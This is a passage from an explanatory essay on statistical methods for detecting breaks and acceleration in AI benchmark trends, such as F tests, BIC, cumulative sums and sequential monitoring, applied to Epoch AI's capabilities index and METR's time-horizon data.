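Analysts commonly search the middle 70% of the series, leaving out 15% at each end, because a line through two or three points fits well whatever the points are. The F of 4.8 in the example falls short of the 5% threshold of 5.9, and even of the 10% threshold of 5.0. The data and the break date are the same as before, and only the way the analyst chose the date has changed. The two lines remove 37.5% of the squared error, which is more than the 31% required at the 5% level when the date is fixed in advance but less than the 42% required when the analyst searched for it.

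In practice the penalty can be even larger. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models choose and interpret machine-learning experiments while a separate, fixed model writes the code. They gave each model two scores. The compute multiplier is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed. The performance multiplier compares final results regardless of the computing used. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted trends to 17 models and looked for a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side.

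The largest F was 26.5 for the compute multiplier and 7.2 for the performance multiplier, both at the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025. If they had fixed that date in advance, noise would have produced an F of at least 7.2 less than 1% of the time. But when they generated 3,000 artificial series without a break and searched each one the same way, 12% had a largest F of at least 7.2. They therefore kept a single trend for the performance multiplier. The break in the compute multiplier passed the same check, because noise produced an F of at least 26.5 less than 0.1% of the time.

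An F of 7.2 is well above Andrews's 5.9, so using that table would have led to the opposite conclusion. The table is for long series, and thresholds are higher in short ones. For a fixed date, the threshold is 3.0 in a long series and 3.63 in one with 20 points. The table also doesn't cover trends, because its theory assumes that the explanatory variables behave alike throughout the series. In a trend line the explanatory variable is time, which keeps rising. *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function* (Vogelsang, 1997) works out the theory for trending series, which need their own critical values. The 5.9 illustrates how searching for a break date raises the threshold, but it isn't suitable for direct use on a chart of AI scores. It is safer to simulate series of the same length, with the same release dates, and search them in the same way.

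Even when a break is significant, its date is uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated their search on 1,000 resampled versions of their data. The search placed the break at GPT-5.2 in 48% of them and at GPT-5.4 in another 20%, with most of the rest at other nearby releases. Casini and Perron explain in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) that only the data around a break are informative about its date, so a longer history would do little to narrow it down. Uncertainty about the date also makes the new rate of progress less certain. The 95% interval for the doubling time after the break was 2.3 to 4.8 months with the date held fixed, and 1.7 to 5.0 months when the date was allowed to vary.

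### More than one break

A test for a single break can fail to detect any break in a series that has two. Casini and Perron mention the case where the first and third periods are alike, as would happen if AI progress sped up for a year and then returned to its old rate. Wherever the analyst splits such a series, at least one side includes both fast and slow progress.

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published the standard method for finding several breaks in a series. For each number of breaks, a computer finds the set of dates that gives the smallest total squared error. This takes little computation because a series of 20 points contains only 210 possible segments. The program can fit a line to each segment once and then look for the best combination.

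The analyst must also choose the number of breaks. One way is to test no breaks against one, then one against two, and so on until another break improves the fit too little. Casini and Perron warn against doing this mechanically, because when there are two breaks the first test can miss both and end the search too early. They recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with every number up to a limit such as five. Most AI series are too short for this to help much, since three breaks in a series of 17 models would leave about four models for each line.

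Another way is to use an information criterion, which adds a penalty for every coefficient to a measure of misfit. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) of a model with p coefficients is, for this purpose,

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + p·ln(n)

where S is that model's sum of squared residuals, and the model with the lowest value wins. In the earlier example, going from one line to two reduces the first term by 20·ln(80/50), or 9.4. The two extra coefficients cost 3.0 each, so two lines win by 3.4. If the break date counts as a coefficient too, they still win, but only by 0.4.

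So BIC selects a break that Andrews's threshold would reject. Andrews chose thresholds that give a stated rate of false alarms, while the ordinary BIC penalty depends only on the numbers of data points and coefficients, not on how many break dates the analyst tried. Casini and Perron cite simulations in which sequential tests estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did, although they also mention newer criteria designed for breaks. A break that BIC favors by less than a point, like this one, is weak evidence.

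### Why AI data strain the tests

An AI series may have 20 observations, while economists and climate researchers often have hundreds. Leaving out 15% at each end of a series that short excludes the three newest models, which are often the ones in dispute. Including them means fitting a line to two or three scores, so a single unusual model can determine the slope.

Because a frontier series is a running maximum, one lucky score can also create a plateau followed by what looks like a burst of progress. Suppose a model with a true level of 120 gets a lucky score of 135. A successor with a true level of 130 may then never enter the series, and the chart stays flat until a model scores above 135.

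Some analysts carry the current record forward to every day until the next one. This adds points without adding information, and F is very sensitive to the number of points. If r is the share of squared error that the second line removes, then for a line with two coefficients

F = (n − 4)/2 · r/(1 − r)

In the example, r is 0.375. If an analyst turned the 20 scores into 730 daily values with the same r, F would rise from 4.8 to 218 even though no more models had been tested. Epoch AI uses daily values in some of its work on acceleration, but to compare forecasts rather than to calculate F. It also checked its rankings by dropping whole blocks of days, 10% of the series at a time, a sensible precaution when neighbouring days are nearly identical.

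Errors in AI scores are also correlated. Successive models from one company share training methods and data, so if one is above the trend, the next is likely to be too. A run of scores on the same side of the trend line is easy to mistake for a change in the trend. The clearest evidence of how much this matters comes from climate research. In *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, Vera-Valdés (2026) simulated temperature series with realistic correlation between months. The 5% threshold for the test statistic rose from the usual 1.96 to between 2.5 and 2.6.

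O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's thresholds also perform poorly in some models when variables are highly persistent or the size of the errors changes. They recommend generating thresholds from the data by resampling, but not every form of resampling accounts for correlation. Jaffe and Sherburn built their artificial series by resampling residuals from the single line. Unless they drew the residuals in blocks, this would have broken up any runs and made the thresholds too low. The test statistic for the compute multiplier is far enough above its threshold to allow for a large error of this kind. For the performance multiplier, a higher threshold would only strengthen the decision not to declare a break.

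Errors are most strongly correlated when they accumulate. A better training method usually improves every later model, so a lucky year may raise all later scores. Suppose the underlying rate is constant but each year's gain has an independent error of 5 points. After nine years, the series will typically be about 15 points from its original line, and a test that expects scores to return to the line may well indicate a break. Casini and Perron describe tests designed to work whether errors fade or accumulate, including one that combines analyses of the levels and the gains. But with 20 scores, it is hard to tell which kind of error the series has.

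The newest time horizons are also the least certain, and Casini and Perron warn that a change in the error variance can severely distort a break test. An analyst can partly address this by repeating the whole calculation from the raw results. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks, then the runs within each task, recalculated every model's score, and searched for the break again. When they also left out the two newest models, 82% of the resampled series still showed a break.

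No threshold corrects for choices the analyst made after seeing the chart, such as where to start the trend, whether to use a logarithmic scale, and which benchmark to show. Vera-Valdés moved the starting year of the temperature series between 1955 and 1980, and this changed which of five datasets showed a significant acceleration. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn calculated both of their multipliers from the same runs of the same models, and the choice of measure alone changed the result. A reader who saw only the chart of the compute multiplier would not know that the quality of the final results showed no significant break.

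### Jump, kink or curve

A large F doesn't identify the kind of break. Each of the two lines has its own level and slope, so a jump in level, a change in slope or both can produce it. To tell these apart, an analyst can fit the earlier equation with either J (the jump) or c (the change in slope) set to zero. Setting J to zero produces a kink, in which the two lines meet at the break. According to Casini and Perron, such restrictions, if true, make estimates more precise and tests more powerful.

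Jaffe and Sherburn checked their compute multiplier by fitting a kink, where the lines before and after the break have to meet. The median doubling time after the break was 2.5 months, compared with 2.7 when the lines did not have to meet. The faster rate therefore doesn't depend on allowing a jump at GPT-5.2.

Smooth curvature is harder to rule out. The smoothly accelerating series from the earlier table has neither noise nor a break. Its squared error is 168 around a single line and 8 around two lines that split the series after year 3, so F is 40. If the true trend were straight, noise would produce an F that large at a given date about 0.2% of the time, and at most about 1% of the time at any of the five dates where the series could be split. The test correctly rejects a constant rate, but it would be wrong to conclude that something happened in year 4.

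Vera-Valdés proves that for a large class of upward-curving trends, two lines remove at least a fixed share of the squared error, however long the series becomes. In the formula above, r therefore stays at or above that share as n grows, so F grows without limit and, with enough data, a break test is practically certain to report a break in a trend that has none.

On a curve like this one, the best place to split the series is the middle, so the estimated break moves later as scores accumulate. With only years 0 to 5, it comes after year 2, and with years 0 to 7, it comes after year 3. A real break should stay at the same date, apart from some movement due to noise. If the estimated date keeps moving later, the trend may be curved instead.

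Fitting curves directly avoids the false date, but it may not show which shape the trend has. Vera-Valdés fitted several curves to five datasets of monthly temperatures from 1970 to 2025, each with 672 observations, after allowing for El Niño and the solar cycle. One was a quadratic, in which the rate of warming rises steadily. Another, based on t·log(t), has a rate that rises more and more slowly. Both fits gave significant evidence against a constant rate in all five datasets. The quadratic had the lower BIC, by 8 to 22 points, but both curves tracked the observed temperatures closely, and their margins of error overlapped in projections to 2050.

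With only a few dozen AI scores, the choice between a break and a curve often depends on the analyst's assumptions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, fitted a single break in April 2024, with the slope 1.95 times as steep afterward. Epoch AI acknowledged that a real acceleration might be more continuous and would need other methods.

### Predicting scores the fit has not seen

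When several shapes fit the past about equally well, an analyst can hide the latest scores, fit each shape to the rest, and see which one predicts the hidden scores best. The table shows this test on two noiseless series from the earlier example. In each case, the analyst fits the wrong shape to years 0 to 5 and extends it for two years.

| True series | Shape fitted | Largest miss in years 0–5 | Year 6: forecast and actual | Year 7: forecast and actual |
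|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope break | Quadratic | 2.6 | 193 and 190 | 220 and 210 |
| Smooth acceleration | Two lines | 0.7 | 187 and 190 | 204 and 212 |

Both wrong shapes fit the first six years very well, and with noisy scores the forecasts for year 6 would hardly help show that they are wrong. By year 7 the forecasts miss by 10 and 8 points. Comparing forecasts with new scores also penalizes needless complexity, because a curve fitted to noise in the old scores will usually predict the new ones worse.

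Hiding one stretch of data gives only one comparison, so Epoch AI used an expanding window. It fitted its eight candidate curves to the early part of a series, forecast the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated this until it had used all the data. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their forecast errors over the next six months. A shorter horizon would barely distinguish the curves, as the table shows, and a longer one would leave fewer forecasts to check.

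Like *TasteVal* and the temperature study, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) judges fit on the same data used to fit its curves, in this case because there were so few models. It compares METR's exponential trend with a combination of S-shaped curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. The S-shaped version implied that capabilities would soon level off without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, while METR's exponential implied an ever steeper rise. The scores available in February could not show which was right. Nine months later, METR was still reporting rapid gains on checkable tasks, which counts against an early plateau but can't exclude a later one or a new breakthrough in the meantime.

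Forecast comparisons also have weaknesses. In an expanding window, the same late model is forecast repeatedly, so one exceptional release can decide the ranking. Epoch AI therefore removed observations one at a time and treated a curve as a serious rival if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. It describes this as an approximate technique rather than a formal test. The forecasts were also not entirely blind, because Epoch AI chose its candidate curves in 2026, when it already knew about reasoning models, and then used them to predict scores from 2024 and 2025. The method also needs scores from well after a break, so it provides very little evidence about one that began with the last two or three releases.

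## Detecting a break while it is happening

A break test for a finished series keeps its 5% false-alarm rate only if the analyst runs it once. People who follow AI progress often rerun it after every major release, so noise has many chances to produce a significant result. Suppose an analyst averages the scores' distances from the old trend and tests that average at the 5% level after each release. If the trend hasn't changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% by the fifth release, 19% by the tenth and 25% by the twentieth. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that rerunning a one-shot test on every new observation will eventually find a nonexistent break with probability one. A running total of noise, measured in its own standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed threshold.

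Methods for monitoring live series are designed to account for repeated testing. They differ in what they assume about the old trend and in how they limit false alarms, and both affect how long they take to detect a real break.

### How fast the signal grows

Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, and just after one release the rate doubles to 30. A new model comes out every two months, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the first new model scores 2.5 points above the old trend, the second 5 and the third 7.5.

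An analyst who knows the old line exactly and suspects the right date gets the strongest signal by weighting each score by its expected distance above the line. After n releases, the expected signal in standard errors is

signal = (2.5/2) · √(1² + 2² + … + n²)

which gives 1.25, 2.8 and 4.7 after one, two and three releases. In a single test, noise exceeds 2 standard errors about 2% of the time, so this analyst would usually detect the break after two releases, or four months.

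Each release is farther above the old line than the one before, so the signal grows roughly as the 1.5 power of time. Doubling the noise therefore makes the delay only about 1.6 times as long. Doubling the number of releases cuts the delay by only about a fifth.

### Page's cumulative sum

The Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum in 1954 as a method for quality control. It needs an expected value for each observation and the usual size of the errors. For AI scores, the analyst divides each score's distance above the old line by the standard deviation, which gives z, and updates a running total:

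new total = max(0, old total + z − k)

Subtracting the allowance k, often 0.5, every time keeps ordinary noise from building up. If the total would fall below zero, it restarts at zero, so a long run of poor scores can't hide a later improvement. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a threshold h.

In the example, z averages 1.25, 2.5 and 3.75 for the first three models after the break. With k at 0.5, a total that starts at zero typically rises to 0.75, 2.75 and 6. A threshold of 2 gives an alarm after two releases, but in a series without a break it gives a false alarm about once every 39 releases, or six and a half years. Raising the threshold to 4 delays the alarm to the third release and makes false alarms about one-ninth as frequent.

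According to Bourazas in *Statistical Process Control*, rules that judge only the latest observation work well for large shifts but discard useful recent history. They lag furthest behind a cumulative sum when the jump in level is small. If scores jump by 2 points and then continue at the old rate, a rule that waits for one score 3 standard deviations above the line takes 44 releases on average to detect the jump. A cumulative sum with k at 0.5 and h at 5 takes about 10, with slightly fewer false alarms.

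The cumulative sum also picks up any error in the old line. With twelve releases over two years, the standard error of the old rate is about 1 point a year. If the fitted line is too shallow by that much, scores will be almost 3 points above it after two more years of unchanged progress, and the sum will grow as though a break had occurred. *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes* (Gordon and Pollak, 1997) analyses schemes designed for cases where the analyst only partly knows the state before the change.

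### A boundary for the whole period

A cumulative sum with a fixed threshold will eventually give a false alarm, and the analyst can only choose how often. Chu and colleagues instead fixed the probability of ever raising one. Horváth, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential monitoring for changes from stationarity to mild non-stationarity*, describe the procedure for a series with a constant average. The analyst takes M past observations in which nothing changed, then compares their average with the average of the k observations since. The difference, multiplied by k and divided by the standard deviation, is the detector. It triggers an alarm when it crosses a boundary, which in its simplest form is

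boundary = c · √M · (1 + k/M)

The boundary rises because noise accumulates as new data arrive, and because any error in the historical average counts again with every new observation. The constant c sets the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. A value of about 2.24 gives a probability of 5%.

The analyst can use this on a rising series by first subtracting the old trend. In the example, with 12 past scores, the detector averages 7.5 after three releases, below the boundary of 9.7, and 12.5 after four, above the boundary of 10.4. The alarm therefore usually comes after four releases, or eight months. This estimate is optimistic because the theory assumes a long history and the calculation treats the old slope as known.

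As Chu and colleagues note, the delay also depends on when the break happens. If it came two years into monitoring, the boundary would already have risen to 15.5, and detection would take five or six releases. Boundaries of other shapes start lower, so the detector crosses them sooner after an early break. *Sequential testing for structural stability in approximate factor models* (2017) notes that the shape Chu and colleagues chose has the least power of its family. But in simulations by Horváth and colleagues, the detector crossed the boundary too often after the first few observations, so they raised the boundary there.

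The guarantee also requires a baseline without a break, which *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics* (2025) calls the "noncontamination" assumption. In AI, this conflicts with the need for a long baseline. A baseline that starts in 2022 includes the suspected acceleration of 2024, but one that starts after the acceleration has few scores. A line fitted to a mix of slow and fast progress can hide the next acceleration or falsely signal one.

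### Comparing the last few scores with earlier ones

*End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2002) deals with breaks so recent that only a few observations, possibly one, come after them. Chow's test for that case assumes independent, normally distributed errors, and Andrews replaced this assumption with a comparison against the series' own past. *Tests for an End-of-Sample Bubble in Financial Time Series* (Astill, Harvey and colleagues, 2016) gives the steps. The analyst calculates a statistic, such as the average distance above the trend, for the last m observations and for every earlier stretch of m observations. At the 5% level, the analyst declares a break if the latest value exceeds 95% of the earlier ones.

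If errors tend to come in runs, the earlier stretches contain such runs too, so the threshold allows for them. But past scores are closer to the line than new ones would be, because the analyst fitted the line to them. For the simplest case, *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) describes Andrews's correction, which compares each past observation with an average that excludes it.

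The analyst controls the trade-off through the significance level and the stretch length m. With a small m, the test can detect a break after one or two releases, while a larger m averages out more noise. But an AI series may have too few earlier stretches to compare with the newest one. Twelve past scores contain only ten stretches of three, so the newest stretch would beat them all by chance about once in 11 times. Reaching the 5% level takes at least 19 stretches, or 21 past scores, which is three and a half years of releases in the example. Astill and colleagues tested their versions on simulated series of 100 and 200 observations and still found somewhat too many false alarms in the shorter ones. Andrews's test is designed to be run once, so an analyst who reruns it after every release needs a stricter significance level.

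### A running probability

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, replace the alarm with a probability that changes with each observation. Their method tracks the run length, which is the number of observations since the last break, and keeps a probability for every possible value. When a new score arrives, the computer does the following:

1. It predicts the score separately for each run length, using only the data since that supposed break.
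2. It multiplies each run length's probability by how well the prediction matched the score.
3. It moves a fixed share of the result to a run length of zero, for the possibility of a new break, and lengthens every other run by one.
4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The share in step 3 is the hazard, the assumed chance of a break at each observation. Much like a threshold, it affects how much evidence an analyst needs before concluding that a break has occurred. In a simplified version of the example, the only possibilities are no break or a doubling at the right date, and each score comes in at its expected value. If the analyst expects a break once in 24 releases, the probability of a break is 9% after one release, 68% after two and over 99.9% after three. For an analyst who expects one in 240 releases, the probabilities are about 1%, 17% and 99.6%. The two analysts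 disagree strongly after two releases but agree after three.

Someone still has to decide how probable a break must be before acting. If missing a break does four times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to act at a probability of 20%. The choice of hazard, the assumed chance of a break at each observation, is harder to defend. Adams and MacKay assumed an average of 250 observations between breaks for daily stock returns and 1,000 for weekly counts of mining disasters, in series with hundreds or thousands of observations. AI has had too few agreed breaks to estimate this average.

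The full method is also slower to detect a break than the simplified calculation, because it doesn't assume that the rate will double. It treats the values after a break as unrelated to those before it, so its predictions become less certain just after a break, when there is little new data.

### What lengthens the delay

The next table repeats the signal calculation with fewer convenient assumptions. The third column assumes the analyst knows the old line exactly. The fourth assumes the analyst estimates it from 12 past scores. The last also allows for the possibility that the trend jumped at the break. All values are expected signals, measured in standard errors.

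| Releases since the break | Months | Old line known | Old line estimated | Old line estimated, jump possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

Having to estimate the old trend line weakens the signal more with each release, because the analyst has to extend the line farther beyond the data. The loss is about 15% of the signal after one release and more than 40% after five.

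Not knowing the date of the break raises the threshold instead. An analyst who checks six possible dates after each of six releases a year runs 36 tests. Requiring 3 standard errors in each test keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% a year, and is somewhat stricter than necessary because the tests overlap. At that threshold, the break becomes detectable after three releases if the analyst knows the old line. If the analyst has to estimate the line, the chance of having detected the break is only slightly above 50% after three releases and about 89% after four.

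The last column matters for claims that progress has become permanently faster. A single score above the old line fits a one-off jump as well as a slope break, so it gives no information about the new slope. Even if the analyst rules out a jump, one score two months after the break gives the new rate a standard error of 12 points a year, because an error of 2 points over two months is equivalent to 12 over a year. The newest point may pull a fitted line upward more than any other, but no later score exists yet to confirm it. In the example, the evidence of a steeper slope takes five releases, or ten months, to pass 3 standard errors. An analyst who accepts 2 standard errors because an earlier alarm has already established the date of the break would need four releases.

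These delays still depend on the errors being independent and of a known, constant size. If successive models share errors, a second release adds less information than the table implies.

### Epoch AI's simulated accelerations

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a much shorter delay. In its simulations, model capability rises in a straight line until a set date and then accelerates, while new benchmarks keep getting harder at the old rate. One setup has 600 models over ten years, each tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, with random errors in capability worth about a month of progress. Epoch AI then estimates capabilities from the scores alone, fits two connected lines to the frontier models, and declares an acceleration if the ratio of their slopes exceeds a threshold.

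With moderate noise, this procedure detected a doubling within two to three months when every model accelerated. Detection was 27% faster than when only some models accelerated (the main text gives their share as 25%, an appendix as 10%). Noise had the largest effect, and raising it eightfold made the delay 4.1 times as long, almost exactly what the 1.5-power rule predicts. The same rule implies that an eightfold acceleration should take only about a quarter as long to detect as a doubling, but in the simulations the size of the acceleration hardly mattered. A threshold that rose with the size of the acceleration would help explain this result, which Epoch AI calls surprising.

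Much of the detection speed comes from favorable data. Sixty models a year is ten times the release rate in the worked example. That alone would cut the delay by more than half, although many of those models are not at the frontier. The old trend is also perfectly straight for years. In addition, the published formula for the artificial data adds noise only before the acceleration. If the simulations did the same, the scores after the acceleration, which are needed to detect it, were unrealistically free of noise.

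The procedure also raised false alarms. In artificial data without any acceleration, it declared one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the procedure caught all of them, only about 40% of its alarms would be real at the average rate. The rule uses the slope ratio without accounting for its uncertainty, so a few high scores can easily push the ratio over the threshold. The paper calls the procedure "ad hoc", suggests borrowing from sequential testing, and recommends using an alarm only as a reason to investigate. Epoch AI's shorter summary for general readers repeats the claim of reliable detection within two to three months but omits the false-alarm rate.

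The procedure would also have failed to declare an acceleration in a real case. In data up to November 2025, a year and a half after the estimated break in April 2024, the ratio was 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2. A threshold equal to the change one wants to detect will miss about half of such changes even with plenty of data, because the estimate is as likely to be slightly low as slightly high.

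METR's time horizon measurements give another real example of a delay in confirming a break. *METR time horizons now 10x year* recounts that METR's original report in March 2025 mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, but only six data points supported it. The essay treats METR's January 2026 update as the confirmation, which came about ten months after the original report and up to two years after the change itself.

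### Unreleased models and revised scores

All these calculations count time from when a model's score becomes available, not from when its developer builds it. If a company tests a faster-improving series of models internally for four months before releasing each one, outsiders who need six months of scores to detect the break will detect it ten months after it began. If the company stops releasing models for a while and then releases its best one, a change in slope can look like a plateau followed by a jump. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers only public models, and because METR has limited staff time, it measures some of them late and others not at all.

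A new model's first score is often its least reliable. Epoch AI can include a model in the ECI with only four benchmark results, and warns that developers may publish only their most flattering ones. To counter this, it runs its own tests and collects independent results. But if the developer's results arrive first, the newest point may start too high and fall as other results come in, which would look like an acceleration that faded.

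Later revisions also change the baseline. Because Epoch AI ties the ECI scale to two reference models, new results for either one can stretch or compress the scale. A uniform stretch leaves the slope ratio unchanged if the old and new scores come from the same edition of the index. But an analyst who compares today's scores with a trend line saved a year ago may mistake the stretch for a change in the rate of progress.

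METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models from the earlier version, partly because some were no longer available. The new values were mostly within the old confidence intervals, but small revisions matter when a break is recent. Suppose horizons had been doubling every four months and then began doubling every two. If the first model after the break came two months later, it would be half a doubling above the old trend. A 20% reduction, the largest that METR's fix for a fitting error made to recent models' estimates, would remove almost two thirds of that lead.

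To measure how long a method really takes to detect a break, an analyst has to run it on the scores as they stood on each successive date, because today's corrected series contains information that nobody had at the time.

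## The 2024 acceleration in capability benchmarks

The best-documented candidate for a break in AI progress dates from 2024. Both the ECI and METR's time horizon began to rise faster around then, and developers have since released enough models to apply the tests for a finished series. The results leave little doubt that the measured pace changed, but it is much less certain when it changed, by how much, and whether the change was abrupt or gradual.

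### One break in each series

Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the record ECI score from December 2021 to December 2025 and found that growth sped up from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, a slope ratio of 1.85. It placed the break at April 8, 2024, the date that gave the smallest squared error among 5,000 candidates. The data covered 149 models, 17 of which set a record. To go back as far as 2021, Epoch AI relaxed its usual minimum number of benchmark results per model. It also found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024.

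The statistical evidence for fitting the ECI with two lines instead of one is good but not overwhelming. The two-line fit's BIC is better by 3.4 points, even with the break date counted as a coefficient, and it was also better in about 80% of 2,000 resampled datasets. The published figures imply that adding the break reduces the squared error by about 42%. With 17 data points, that gives an F statistic of about 10, compared with a 5% threshold of 4.6 for a break date fixed in advance. But Epoch AI searched for the date, so the right threshold is higher, and it didn't simulate series without a break to measure how much higher. Its 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date.

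The earlier rate, an average of 8 points a year, is less certain than the later one because it covers very uneven progress. In Epoch AI's data, the record rose by almost 15 points between December 2021 and March 2022, by 7 over the next year, and then by only 1.5 in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. That slow period may partly be an artefact of one high score. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 125.8, with an interval from 115 to 133, while the June version scored only 121.9. If the lower score is more accurate, the pace over those thirteen months was about 5 points a year instead of 1.4. Both rates are far below the later 15 points a year, so the direction of the acceleration is much more certain than its size.

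METR's figures also depend on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR used a new task suite to calculate that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. With the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new suite lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the recent trend steeper. The rate since 2024 is 1.8 times the long-run rate on the old tasks and 2.2 times on the new ones. Epoch AI's estimate of a 40% speedup is lower, probably in part because it places the break in October 2024, which leaves most of that year's gains in the old trend.

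On the old suite, the longest time horizon rose from about 9 minutes in late 2023 to 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Much of that rise fell within the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, but their ability estimates suggest the stretch doesn't explain the acceleration.

### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's first analysis didn't test whether a smooth curve would fit as well as a break. Epoch AI did so in its April 2026 study, which compared these eight candidates, with t as time and y as the score:

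| Candidate | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump and a new rate |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two lines with a break, whichever has the lower BIC | At most one change |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
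| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted each candidate to the ECI, a mathematics index, an index of WeirdML results and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. It used item response theory to build the mathematics index from answers to individual questions, which ranged from school competition problems to the research-level problems in FrontierMath.

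In the expanding-window comparison, the first training window ended in June 2024 for the ECI, January 2024 for time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI ranked the curves by the root mean square error of their six-month forecasts.

It repeated these analyses with four versions of the data. The first contained only record-setting models. The second contained all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third carried each record forward day by day. The fourth spread each gain evenly over the days between two records, so that frequent releases wouldn't be mistaken for faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

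The three measures that accelerated were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the time horizon and the mathematics index. The model that forecast them best, the reasoning split, has a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Several smooth curves forecast almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

A single line fitted the WeirdML scores best, and Epoch AI suggests the test's conditions may be the reason. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that developers have not emphasized in recent reinforcement learning. If that explanation is right, the acceleration is real but limited to settings that developers have emphasized.

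WeirdML's short early record may instead have hidden an acceleration. If six scores were spread evenly over the year before reasoning models, and each had an error of 2 points, the estimated rate for that year would have a standard error of about 2.4 points a year. A true rate of 8 points a year could then easily look like 10 or 11, which would make a later rise to 15 seem much smaller than it was.

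### Reasoning models as the explanation

Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models has an advantage for the months when developers were releasing both. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google had released six days earlier, scored 135.2, then the highest score of any model without reasoning. A curve that depends only on the date has to predict almost the same score for both. Separate lines also allow a jump in scores, whereas the standard piecewise method makes the two lines meet.

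Epoch AI updated the estimate with data from September 1, 2026. The record for reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first ones. The record for other models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. At the start of the trend for reasoning models, the two trends are about 4.7 points apart, or roughly nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

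The joined lines put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. But this kind of fit tends to date a jump too early, because the steeper line has to meet the old one. Extended backward, the line for reasoning models crosses the other line in February 2024. A jump in September could therefore produce an estimated break in the spring, even if nothing had changed by then.

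A more serious difficulty is that models without reasoning also sped up. In the updated data, their highest score rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points over the next eleven months, or about 11 points a year. That is much closer to the pace of the reasoning models than to the average of 6. These scores have wide uncertainty intervals, and GPT-4's high score exaggerates the contrast, but the faster pace began before September and continued in models that don't reason at length.

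Epoch AI itself treats the reasoning label as an imperfect proxy for three changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers gave models more computing power to answer each question, used more reinforcement learning and trained models to write out intermediate steps. If reinforcement learning was already improving non-reasoning models in early 2024, that would explain why their progress accelerated too. Benchmark scores alone can't separate these causes, because the same models usually had all three changes.

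### Four growth curves that fit METR's data

METR's results are even less informative about the shape of the trend. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimated the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, then tried four paths for ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. Ability is measured on a logarithmic scale of task length, so a straight line means that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, which Moss estimated at 4.3 months (95% range 3.7 to 5.1).

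All four curves fitted the scores, and predicted individual results left out of the fit, about equally well. On the straight line, models complete half of all month-long tasks by September 2028 on average. The quadratic gives November 2027, and on the curve with a ceiling, models almost never reach that level. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. Fitting it to the scores hardly changed the date Moss had assumed beforehand, so the scores contained almost no information about that date.

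This result does not necessarily contradict Epoch AI's finding of acceleration in the same version of METR's measure. Epoch AI published two months later, after METR had added Claude Opus 4.6 and other strong models. It also judged curves by their forecasts, whereas Moss judged them by their fit to results from the period already covered, where gentle curves differ least.

Moss's analysis isn't evidence against a break in 2024 either. The main version uses only Time Horizon 1.1 scores, which begin around when the trend changed and so contain very little of the old trend. When Moss added METR's older scores, the data had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. Moss didn't test two lines on the combined data because the computation took too long.

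### The forecast of a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the February 2026 paper on S-shaped curves, argues that the recent gains could be the middle of a rise that is about to level off. Its simplest model is

time horizon = γ · σ(δ₁·date + δ₂)

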